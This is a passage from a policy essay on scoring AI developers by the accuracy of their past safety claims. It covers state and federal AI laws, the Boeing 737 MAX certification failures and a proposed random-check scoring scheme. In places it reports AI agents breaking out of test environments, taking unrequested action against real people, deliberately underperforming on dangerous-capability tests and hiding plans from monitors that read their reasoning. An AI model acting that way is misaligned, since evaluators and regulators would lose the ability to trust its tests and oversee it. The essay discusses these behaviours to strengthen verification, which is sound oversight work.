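Incident reports will be less useful because developers have to report so few incidents. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that developers must report an incident only if it caused death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or involved a model deceiving people in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. Earlier drafts of SB 53 set a lower threshold for reporting. The higher threshold spares companies work, but a regulator who hears about only the most serious incidents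 learns little about which developers are getting careless.

The law's biggest gap is in verification. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but must first find out that a statement is false. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits of some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. The law will therefore probably produce many safety claims but few that have been confirmed or refuted, which a record of developers' accuracy would require.

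Employees could fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing safety risks if they report conduct they reasonably believe poses a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This probably covers someone who reports that a developer hid a dangerous result. It may not cover someone who reports that the developer tested the wrong version of a harmless model, even though the mistake would also show that its system cards are unreliable.

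The law sets no formula for choosing cases, so the Attorney General can presumably prioritize a developer that has misled the public before. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the state is willing to examine a company's past assurances in detail, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out whether the next system card is accurate.

### Trust, verification and sorting incident reports

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. As the study describes the law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The study recommends that California strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, and ensure that the government receives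 enough information about serious incidents.

The law gives every developer it covers the same freedom to design its practices, whether or not the developer's earlier claims were true. A track record could still help officials decide whose claims to verify first.

Ziosi and colleagues also count how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The state's expert group had already warned in 2025 that incidents would be hard to define and that the government might lack the resources to monitor the reports. Officials could read the most serious reports first, but developers would influence that order because they write the reports. Suppose that Birch has twice described an escape from a test environment as minor when it was not. If it describes a third escape the same way, an official who sorts reports by the developer's own descriptions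 will leave that one until near the end.

Officials could avoid this by comparing each report with what they later learn about the incident. They could then follow up less with a developer whose descriptions prove accurate, even if it reports many incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York enacted a similar law in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), Illinois based its law on the other two and added some requirements.

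New York's AI law lets past conduct affect punishment. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher fine gives a developer that has already broken the law more reason to take care, but it doesn't require anyone to evaluate the developer. Even $3 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

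Because the three laws are similar, developers' records should be easier to compare. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, which could make the state rules a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same convergence on published safety frameworks in Michigan and Massachusetts bills. But if each state collects only its own reports, no official will see a developer's whole record. A developer's second violation might also count as its first if it happens in another state.

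### The FRONTIER Act

Federal law could replace much of this. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
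|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; normally report on risks from internal use every three months |
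| Very large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argues in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to AI spending spares smaller companies needless red tape. It would also put Alder and Birch, which are about the same size, in the same tier with the same basic duties. The fines for breaking the reporting and verification rules don't depend on a developer's history either, and the maximum is $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

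But the bill lets past conduct affect scrutiny of very large developers in several ways. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to validate earlier findings, check whether the developer had fixed a problem, or follow up on a serious incident. A developer with frequent incidents would probably get more of these assessments, although the bill doesn't require it.

The verifier would also decide how often to report beyond the six-month minimum, based on the nature, severity and evolution of the risks. A strict verifier might reasonably conclude that a developer with a history of ignoring warnings poses more risk, while a lenient one could consider only what the model can do.

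The closest thing to an accuracy record would come from notices that verifiers must send after an assessment. The developer must tell the verifier within 14 days what it has done, or will do, about the recommended fixes, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether this is adequate. The developer then sends the Under Secretary a report with its safety framework, the main findings and the verifier's opinion. If the verifier later determines that one of the developer's statements in this report is no longer accurate or is misleading, it must inform the Under Secretary within seven days. Officials would therefore learn which developers' reports contained such statements. The rule doesn't cover claims in system cards.

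For those, the bill bans knowingly inaccurate statements, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This sensibly separates dishonesty from honest error when courts decide punishment. A regulator who wants to predict future false claims would need to record honest errors too, because a developer that is often wrong in good faith still needs checking.

The yearly audits could create the industry's first systematic compliance records. The auditor must describe every material departure from the developer's safety framework and the reason for it, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Incident data would be much less public, because the Under Secretary would publish only combined, anonymous figures. Birch's customers could not tell from these how many incidents it had, though officials could still count them.

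### Judging the verifiers

The bill treats a verifier's track record more strictly than a developer's. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

This partly answers Weil's worry that auditors whom developers choose and pay will be lenient. A verifier that overlooks problems to keep one client risks losing its whole business. But that risk deters leniency only if someone discovers the overlooked problems, and the catastrophic failures that would reveal them are rare. In Gujarat, auditors began reporting honestly under a system in which technicians rechecked a random sample of their readings soon afterward. The Under Secretary could order similar rechecks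 under the power to reproduce a verifier's findings, but the bill doesn't require them to be random or regular.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade more organisations to enter a new and risky market, but it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty a careless verifier faces.

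According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's history. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, a clause aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Escalating fines like New York's could therefore disappear unless Congress added its own.

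The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction on July 23 and its referral to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had passed a House committee over the summer had reached the floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

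### Examinations for cause

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that government teams examine large AI developers on a schedule, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent supervisors at the largest banks. The teams would test the models, check whether each developer follows its safety framework, and judge whether the framework is good enough. The rules would cover every developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

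Private verifiers could join later if enough competent ones emerge. Their fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and the government would eventually assign one of the two verifiers for each type of risk. This arrangement is closer to the successful system in Gujarat than the FRONTIER Act is. ARI also opposes immunity for verifiers once the public depends mainly on their work.

An incident report, a whistleblower or a marked disagreement between two examiners could prompt a "for-cause" examination in addition to the scheduled ones. ARI would also require quarterly reports on how far AI systems have taken over a developer's own research, and findings from examining these reports could lead to stricter reporting duties. The blueprint does not score past accuracy, but it comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to setting scrutiny by track record, because examiners' findings can change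 what a developer must do next. Every developer would still get the scheduled examinations, however good its record.

ARI tries to protect honest reporting. Developers would face no penalty for correcting their own filing errors in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone. Knowingly false statements and missing records would bring penalties.

But a developer may still hesitate to report an incident if the report leads to a for-cause examination, which takes staff time and may delay a release. Suppose an examination costs the developer $2 million and a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of coming out. Reporting then costs $2 million, while hiding costs, on average, a tenth of the examination's cost plus a tenth of the fine. The fine for hiding must therefore be more than $18 million for reporting to be cheaper. A single fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California,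 would be far too small. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could reach $18 million after 18 days of concealment if a court imposed the maximum.

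## When is a good record a poor reason to check less?

None of these laws stops officials from checking a developer less because its earlier claims held up. Often that would be sensible, since it frees staff to check less reliable companies. But a clean record is very weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and accuracy about old models may not carry over to new ones. A company can also exploit officials' trust, as the history of Boeing and its regulator suggests. Relying on records also favours established companies, and officials can use records to reward friends or punish critics. These problems all have partial remedies, most of which involve keeping some checks however good the record is.

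### Rare disasters

Suppose that Alder has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release independently had a probability p of causing one, the chance of 20 clean releases would be (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest probability that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A developer with a 14% chance of catastrophe at every release would still get through 20 releases without one about one time in 20. Alder's record makes rates above 14% implausible, but it can't rule out 10% or 5%. Longer records help only slowly:

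| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest rate per release at 95% confidence | Time needed at four releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 15 months |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 100 | 3% | 25 years |
| 300 | 1% | 75 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 years |

Even a 1% chance of catastrophe at each release would be alarming, and Alder would need 75 years to show that its rate was no higher.

A clean record also does little to separate careful developers from careless ones. A developer with a 0.1% risk per release has a 98% chance of 20 clean releases, and one with a 1% risk has an 82% chance. If an evaluator initially thinks Alder is equally likely to be either kind, 20 clean releases should raise the estimated probability that it is the careful kind from 50% to only 55%. Combining several developers' records gives a larger sample but shows only how safe they are on average.

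The best reply is to score developers on things that happen more often than catastrophes, such as near misses and checks of their claims. Neither Alder nor Birch has caused a catastrophe, so their outcome records look the same. But all 20 of Alder's checked claims held up, while six of Birch's 20 failed. If the two companies were equally reliable, all six failures would be among Birch's claims only about 1% of the time.

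By the same arithmetic, Alder's true rate of false claims could still be as high as 14% after 20 checked claims. But a system card contains many claims, so an evaluator who checked 15 per release would have 300 results after 20 releases. Those results would be weaker evidence than 300 independent ones, because claims in one card often depend on the same staff and methods.

Near misses in AI testing are already common enough to compare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one of its own in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given AI agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October, it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time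 monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests.

An evaluator could compare how quickly organisations notice such incidents, report them and fix the cause. Simply counting incidents would encourage organisations to suppress reports, as employers have done with injuries. A developer whose agents never escape from their test environments could still be badly wrong about whether its models can help someone build biological weapons.

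### A new model may not behave like the old one

Suppose Alder based its earlier claims about its models' behaviour on a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning, and all the claims were true. If Alder's next model can plan something harmful without writing the plan down, the same staff could take the same care and still publish a false claim. Alder's record would still be good evidence that the company believes what it publishes, but much weaker evidence that its monitor works on the new model.

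This concern seems real. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), describes how the institute has tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In AISI's tests of models before release, many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

The problem also affects outsiders who check developers' claims. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how advances in AI could make it harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. If audits became worse at finding faults, fewer claims would be found false, and developers' accuracy records would improve even if their claims were becoming less accurate.

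A model that behaves differently when tested could mislead a developer and an evaluator in the same way. If it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a rerun will confirm the developer's wrong score. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings from December 2025. Models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. Models have changed so quickly that a year-old result offers little reassurance about current ones.

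A record that covers only released models may also miss some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge while developers are still building the models.

One remedy is to let evidence lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would do a new review after a new release or a serious incident, and would examine things that change more slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, at regular intervals.

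An evaluator could treat a developer's record in the same way. Evidence that Alder keeps proper test records and corrects its mistakes would carry over to the next model, but evidence that its monitor catches misbehaviour would do so only after someone had tested the monitor on that model, for instance by planting misbehaviour for it to catch.

This remedy depends on someone deciding how much a model differs from earlier ones. If new models get more scrutiny, developers have a reason to describe them as minor updates. Boeing had a similar reason to present the 737 MAX as a minor update when it designed the plane.

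### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A company values being trusted partly because it can exploit that trust. If Alder's trusted status saves it $3 million a year in audits and delays, and hiding one bad test result would earn it $100 million by letting it beat a rival to market, then hiding the result would be profitable even if Alder lost the status for 30 years. This is a larger version of the problem in Harrington's model, where violations are concentrated in the trusted group.

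The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, so it relies heavily on trust. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the plans covering new flight-control software called MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

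Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. But MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could activate it, and most pilots did not know it existed.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes several occasions on which the FAA might have learned of the danger:

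- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that the four authorized representatives who knew about the test told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed.
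- In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS also brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

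The Lion Air plane had a near miss the day before it crashed. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out how to cut power to the system that MCAS was moving. The captain later reported several warnings but didn't mention that the crew had used the cutoff switches, which saved the plane. Others may learn little from a near miss if the report omits the crucial detail.

### What the inquiries blamed

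The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also argued that the FAA had become too close to the company it regulated.

In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, gave more weight to the process. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedures, but that these did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that Boeing's process did not give the staff who acted for the FAA enough independence.

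These conclusions are compatible, and together they show a weakness in compliance records. Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the ten-second test, so its silence would not have appeared in a record of broken rules. The House committee argues that the case shows the need for a duty to disclose such results. A similar duty would require AI developers to disclose test results that undermine a safety claim.

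The inquiries disagreed about whether treating the MAX as a new plane would have helped. Boeing certified it as a version of the 1967 original, so the analysis could focus on what had changed. Witnesses told an expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that a full certification would not have made the plane safer. The House committee thought a full certification might have revealed how MCAS affected the rest of the plane and its pilots. Nobody can test the House committee's view, but it seems more plausible because engineers had assessed MCAS too narrowly.

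### Did Boeing's record give a warning?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts several warnings in Boeing's earlier record. In 2013, batteries on its 787 caught fire twice, and regulators grounded the model for three and a half months. Accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission.

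By 2015, the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, mostly because the company had failed to fix known problems, prevent them from recurring or report them promptly. The FAA also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. Boeing, whose gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion, settled the cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement.

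The battery fires and the divided loyalties were the most relevant warnings, because they concerned safety assessments and the delegation itself. An evaluator who took them seriously would have checked Boeing's assessment of MCAS more closely. Many of the other cases concerned production faults, such as misshapen fasteners and tools left inside planes, which are weaker evidence of whether a new flight-control system is safe.

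Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. The committee selected them after the crashes and did not investigate how other manufacturers handled delegated work. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether Boeing's record was unusually bad.

The FAA delegated work to Boeing under a general programme, so the case is not a simple example of a regulator misled by a good record. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG reported that the FAA still had no risk-based system for overseeing Boeing's delegated staff. A scheme that counted Boeing's failures might have led to closer checks. But the FAA also needed to directly examine the most dangerous new parts of the design, whatever Boeing's record.

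### How the FAA returned Boeing's powers

After the crashes, the FAA took back the power to issue the airworthiness certificate that confirms each finished 737 MAX is safe to operate. In 2022, it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. This let the FAA check each finished plane, but it did not address the flaw in the approved design that led to the MAX crashes.

FAA certification did not prevent every production fault. In January 2024, when the FAA rather than Boeing was issuing the certificates for MAX planes, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month and raised the cap to 42 in 2025, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

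From September 29, 2025, Boeing could issue some of the certificates again. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue them in alternate weeks, which would free FAA inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) gave the task back to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 planes. It explained that its findings about production quality over eight months had been comparable whichever of the two issued the certificates.

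Alternating weeks is a good way to test whether a company deserves more trust, because it compares the company's work with the regulator's under similar conditions. But Boeing knew whose week it was, so it could have taken extra care during its own. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures. Even if the results matched perfectly, they would show only that Boeing was as good as the FAA at finding ordinary faults, and eight months is too short to reveal much about rare ones.

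The FAA kept closer control over new designs. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had itself done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other new or safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency approved the larger MAX 10 in October, and that this approval triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. In late November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

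This division of work is a reasonable way to guard against misplaced trust. An AI evaluator could similarly let a developer with a good record run routine tests that have worked on several similar models, while testing new abilities and the most important safeguards itself.

### Newcomers without a record

Suppose that Cedar, a new company, releases its first advanced model and has no record of confirmed or failed claims. If evaluators assume the worst, Cedar will face checks that Alder avoids, which will give established companies some protection from competition. If they assume the best, Birch could close down and reopen under another name to escape its record.

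The insurance formula gives a company with no record the industry average as a neutral starting score. The table uses invented values of 15% for the share of all developers' checked claims that fail and 9 for K.

| Developer | Checked claims | Failed claims | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Birch | 20 | 6 | 25.3% |
| Cedar, at first | 0 | 0 | 15.0% |
| Cedar, after nine successful checks | 9 | 0 | 7.5% |

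Cedar would at first get more scrutiny than Alder and less than Birch. This would disadvantage Cedar if it is as careful as Alder, but it could catch up quickly by inviting early checks. Evaluators might need to pay for those checks, since a new company may not be able to afford them.

Giving older evidence less weight would reduce Alder's advantage further. If Alder's 20 claims came equally from its last four models, and each claim lost half its weight whenever Alder released another model, they would count as about 9.4 claims. Alder's estimated failure rate would rise to 7.3%, almost the same as Cedar's after nine checks. But Birch's failures would also count for less, and all the estimates would rest on less evidence.

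Changes of staff and ownership raise a similar problem. If Birch bought Alder and replaced its testers, Alder's good record would be weak evidence about the next system card. But if a takeover erased bad records as well, companies could use takeovers to escape closer checks. One solution is to let a good record lapse when the people responsible for it leave, but pass a bad record to the new owner until later checks show an improvement. This is harsh on an owner who buys a careless company to reform it, so those later checks should come soon.

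### Critics and favourites

Officials could also misuse records for political reasons. Suppose Cedar publicly opposes a bill that the regulator supports, and officials respond by checking 50 of its claims and only 10 of Alder's. If 10% of each company's claims are false, officials will find about five false claims at Cedar and one at Alder. They could then cite those five to justify checking Cedar even more.

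Using failure rates instead of totals would remove this bias. But officials could still pick Cedar's most doubtful claims to check, so a fair comparison needs claims chosen at random.

Boeing's history illustrates the opposite danger, that a regulator goes easy on a company it favours. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In an early 2020 survey of FAA staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

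Both kinds of abuse would be easier to detect if the regulator published how it calculates a score and what counts as a failed claim, because outsiders could then tell whether it had treated two companies alike. The regulator could still keep secret which claims it will check next. Even with published rules, someone would still have to judge whether an ambiguous claim was false and how serious the error was.

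Developers therefore also need a way to appeal. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors in an audit, without undue influence over its conclusions. They also want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. In Boeing's case, private requests to the regulator's senior managers served as a kind of appeal, and the experts who were overruled had little recourse. A safer system would record each appeal and its outcome in writing, have people outside the regulator's management decide it, and let the regulator's experts appeal when managers overrule them.

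Companies, especially those with many lawyers, could use appeals to delay scrutiny. The regulator could prevent this by continuing a check while the appeal is pending and correcting the record if the company wins.

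## How would a record-based scheme for system cards work?

A checker would pick claims at random from each system card, test them, and use the results to decide how closely to check the developer's next card. The checker could be a regulator, an independent evaluator or a large customer. The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing proposal, but other fields have tested its main parts. The random selection comes from OSHA, the credibility weight from workers' compensation insurance, the rechecks from the auditing trial in Gujarat, and the reward for self-reporting from EPA. Nobody seems to have combined these parts or applied them to AI developers.

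The scheme would suit claims about test scores, safeguards and procedures. Telling a reliable developer from an unreliable one would take dozens of checks, and careless developers would be easier to catch than dishonest ones.

### Finding claims that someone can check

A system card is mostly prose, so the checker first has to pick out the claims. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues did this for parts of the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026). Their software found 178 statements about self-harm, violence and bias. Three researchers then read them all and kept 56 as claims, discarding statements that only described a test or a plan.

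Outsiders could test 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts to the model. Eighteen of the others described the model's inner workings or tests that outsiders couldn't repeat, and six concerned a single component, such as a filter, on its own. No prompt could settle whether the last three were true. A checker with access to the company's records and components could probably test some of these 27 claims too.

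Some kinds of claim should stay out of the score altogether:

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it | Counts towards the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model scored 0.59 on a virology test | Rerun the test | Yes |
| Safeguard in place | A filter blocks requests for help with evading DNA screening | Try to get past the filter on the released version | Yes |
| Procedure followed | Staff tested the final version before release | Compare test logs with the release date and interview staff | Yes |
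| Absence of a hidden trait | The model has no secret goals | Tests of behaviour can't settle it | No |
| Forecast of catastrophe | The model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Nobody can observe the probability | No |

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, or set bounds on how biased it is. The tests can't show that it has no secret goal, because a model that hid one during testing would give the same answers as a model without one. Looking inside the model may help. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors reading a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. But outside checkers rarely get that kind of access, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to settle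 whether a model has a secret goal.

Forecasts of catastrophe are unsuitable for the record because years without a catastrophe hardly confirm them. The facts behind a forecast, such as test results, can still enter the record. Experts should also examine the safety reasoning for every new model, whatever the developer's score.

Every claim must name the exact version of the model it describes. Otherwise, a developer whose claim failed could answer that the checker had tested a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine label their versions, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that customers are using the model described in the system card. DeepSeek, for instance, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors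 with deeper access compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the released one.

### Drawing and grading the claims

Suppose the checker draws 20 claims at random from each card, with a fixed number from each of the three suitable kinds. The developer learns which claims were drawn only after publishing the card, so it can't take extra care over them. SecureBio's biology retest took 18 days, and nobody could do 20 of those for every model, so most of the checks would have to be reruns of automated tests or comparisons of records.

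Random draws find common errors quickly and rare ones slowly. If one claim in five is wrong, 14 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim. The same chance takes 59 draws if one claim in 20 is wrong, and 299 if one in 100 is wrong. For the same reason, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for auditing the research that AI systems do for their developers, would have auditors use warning signs to catch rare failures early, such as evidence that no human had reviewed a piece of work. Auditors would still choose some audits at random to follow trends.

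The checker should therefore also test some claims because they are important or look doubtful. If one of these claims fails, that can lead to a fix or a further test, but it should not affect the score. Otherwise a developer could get a worse score only because the checker suspected the developer and looked harder.

Before each test, the checker writes down which result would count as a failure, including a margin for chance. Brundage and colleagues recommend this to stop auditors from fitting their conclusions to early findings. The checker then grades the claim as upheld, unclear or wrong.

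An experiment by Moshood and colleagues shows why people need to review apparent failures. They took 97 harmful requests from a public test, used software to produce 1,836 reworded versions, and sent them all to both models. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a reworded one. Three researchers reviewed these cases and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the model had not really complied. A checker that relied on the automatic graders would have recorded about 16 times as many failures as the researchers confirmed.

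Even the 19 confirmed failures are open to interpretation. The researchers counted them as contradicting six of the nine claims this method could test, but they make up only about 0.6% of the reworded requests whose originals the models had refused. They disprove a claim that a model always refuses, but not a claim that it almost always does.

One of the six claims was that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Anthropic made this claim when describing the results of one bias test. The researchers counted it as contradicted because the model listed ethnic slurs in response to a different kind of request. The list is a real fault, and the model produced it in all four repeats. But Anthropic could reasonably reply that its claim never covered such requests, so "unclear" might be the fairest grade.

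Developers need a right of reply before a grade becomes final. They might get two weeks to send evidence, after which someone other than the original grader would make the decision and publish the reply. The checker leaves claims that remain unclear out of the score, unless they are unclear because the developer withheld the evidence without a good reason. The checker grades those claims as wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for audits, and financial auditors already follow one.

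### Turning grades into a score

Suppose that 80% of all developers' checked claims hold up, and that K, the number of checks at which a developer's own record gets half the weight, is 10. Both values are invented. With them, the insurers' credibility formula gives the same result as crediting every developer with ten earlier checks, eight of them successful:

score = (claims upheld + 8) / (claims checked + 10)

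| Developer | Claims checked | Claims upheld | Weight of own record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Perfect, few checks | 5 | 5 (100%) | 0.33 | 87% |
| Poor, few checks | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.33 | 73% |
| Good, many checks | 40 | 38 (95%) | 0.80 | 92% |
| Poor, many checks | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.80 | 64% |

After five checks, a perfect record and a poor one lead to fairly similar scores, as they should, because luck could easily explain the difference. A developer of average reliability would have all five claims upheld 33% of the time, and three or fewer upheld 26% of the time. After 40 checks, luck is a poor explanation, because the same developer would have 38 or more claims upheld less than 1% of the time, and 24 or fewer about 0.3% of the time.

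These odds hold only if the claims are independent. If one badly configured test produced ten of a developer's false claims, the evidence is weaker than it looks, and the checker might count the ten as one failure.

The real average and the right K are unknown, but the checker could estimate both in a first round that gives every developer the same number of random checks. If developers differ widely in reliability, K should be lower so that each developer's own record counts for more.

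### The four assurance levels

The score needs a scale on which scrutiny can rise. Brundage and colleagues provide one with their four assurance levels, which describe how deeply an auditor looks and how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
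| 2. Moderate | Several months or more; partial access to model internals, samples of test logs, past incidents and staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, constant monitoring and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; major secret training runs; changes that undermine earlier findings | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
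| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The difference between the first two levels matters most for system cards. At level 1, an auditor can run tests on the model but largely relies on the company's account of its own tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. Checking claims about procedures therefore requires at least some level 2 access.

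Levels 3 and 4 are still goals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

### How much scrutiny the score adds

The model's capability sets a minimum that no record can reduce. Following Brundage and colleagues, this could be a level 1 audit for any model within about a year of the best, and level 2 for the leading companies. The score then determines what the checker adds:

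| Score | Added scrutiny |
|---|---|
| 85% or more | None |
| 75% to 84% | Ten more random checks per card |
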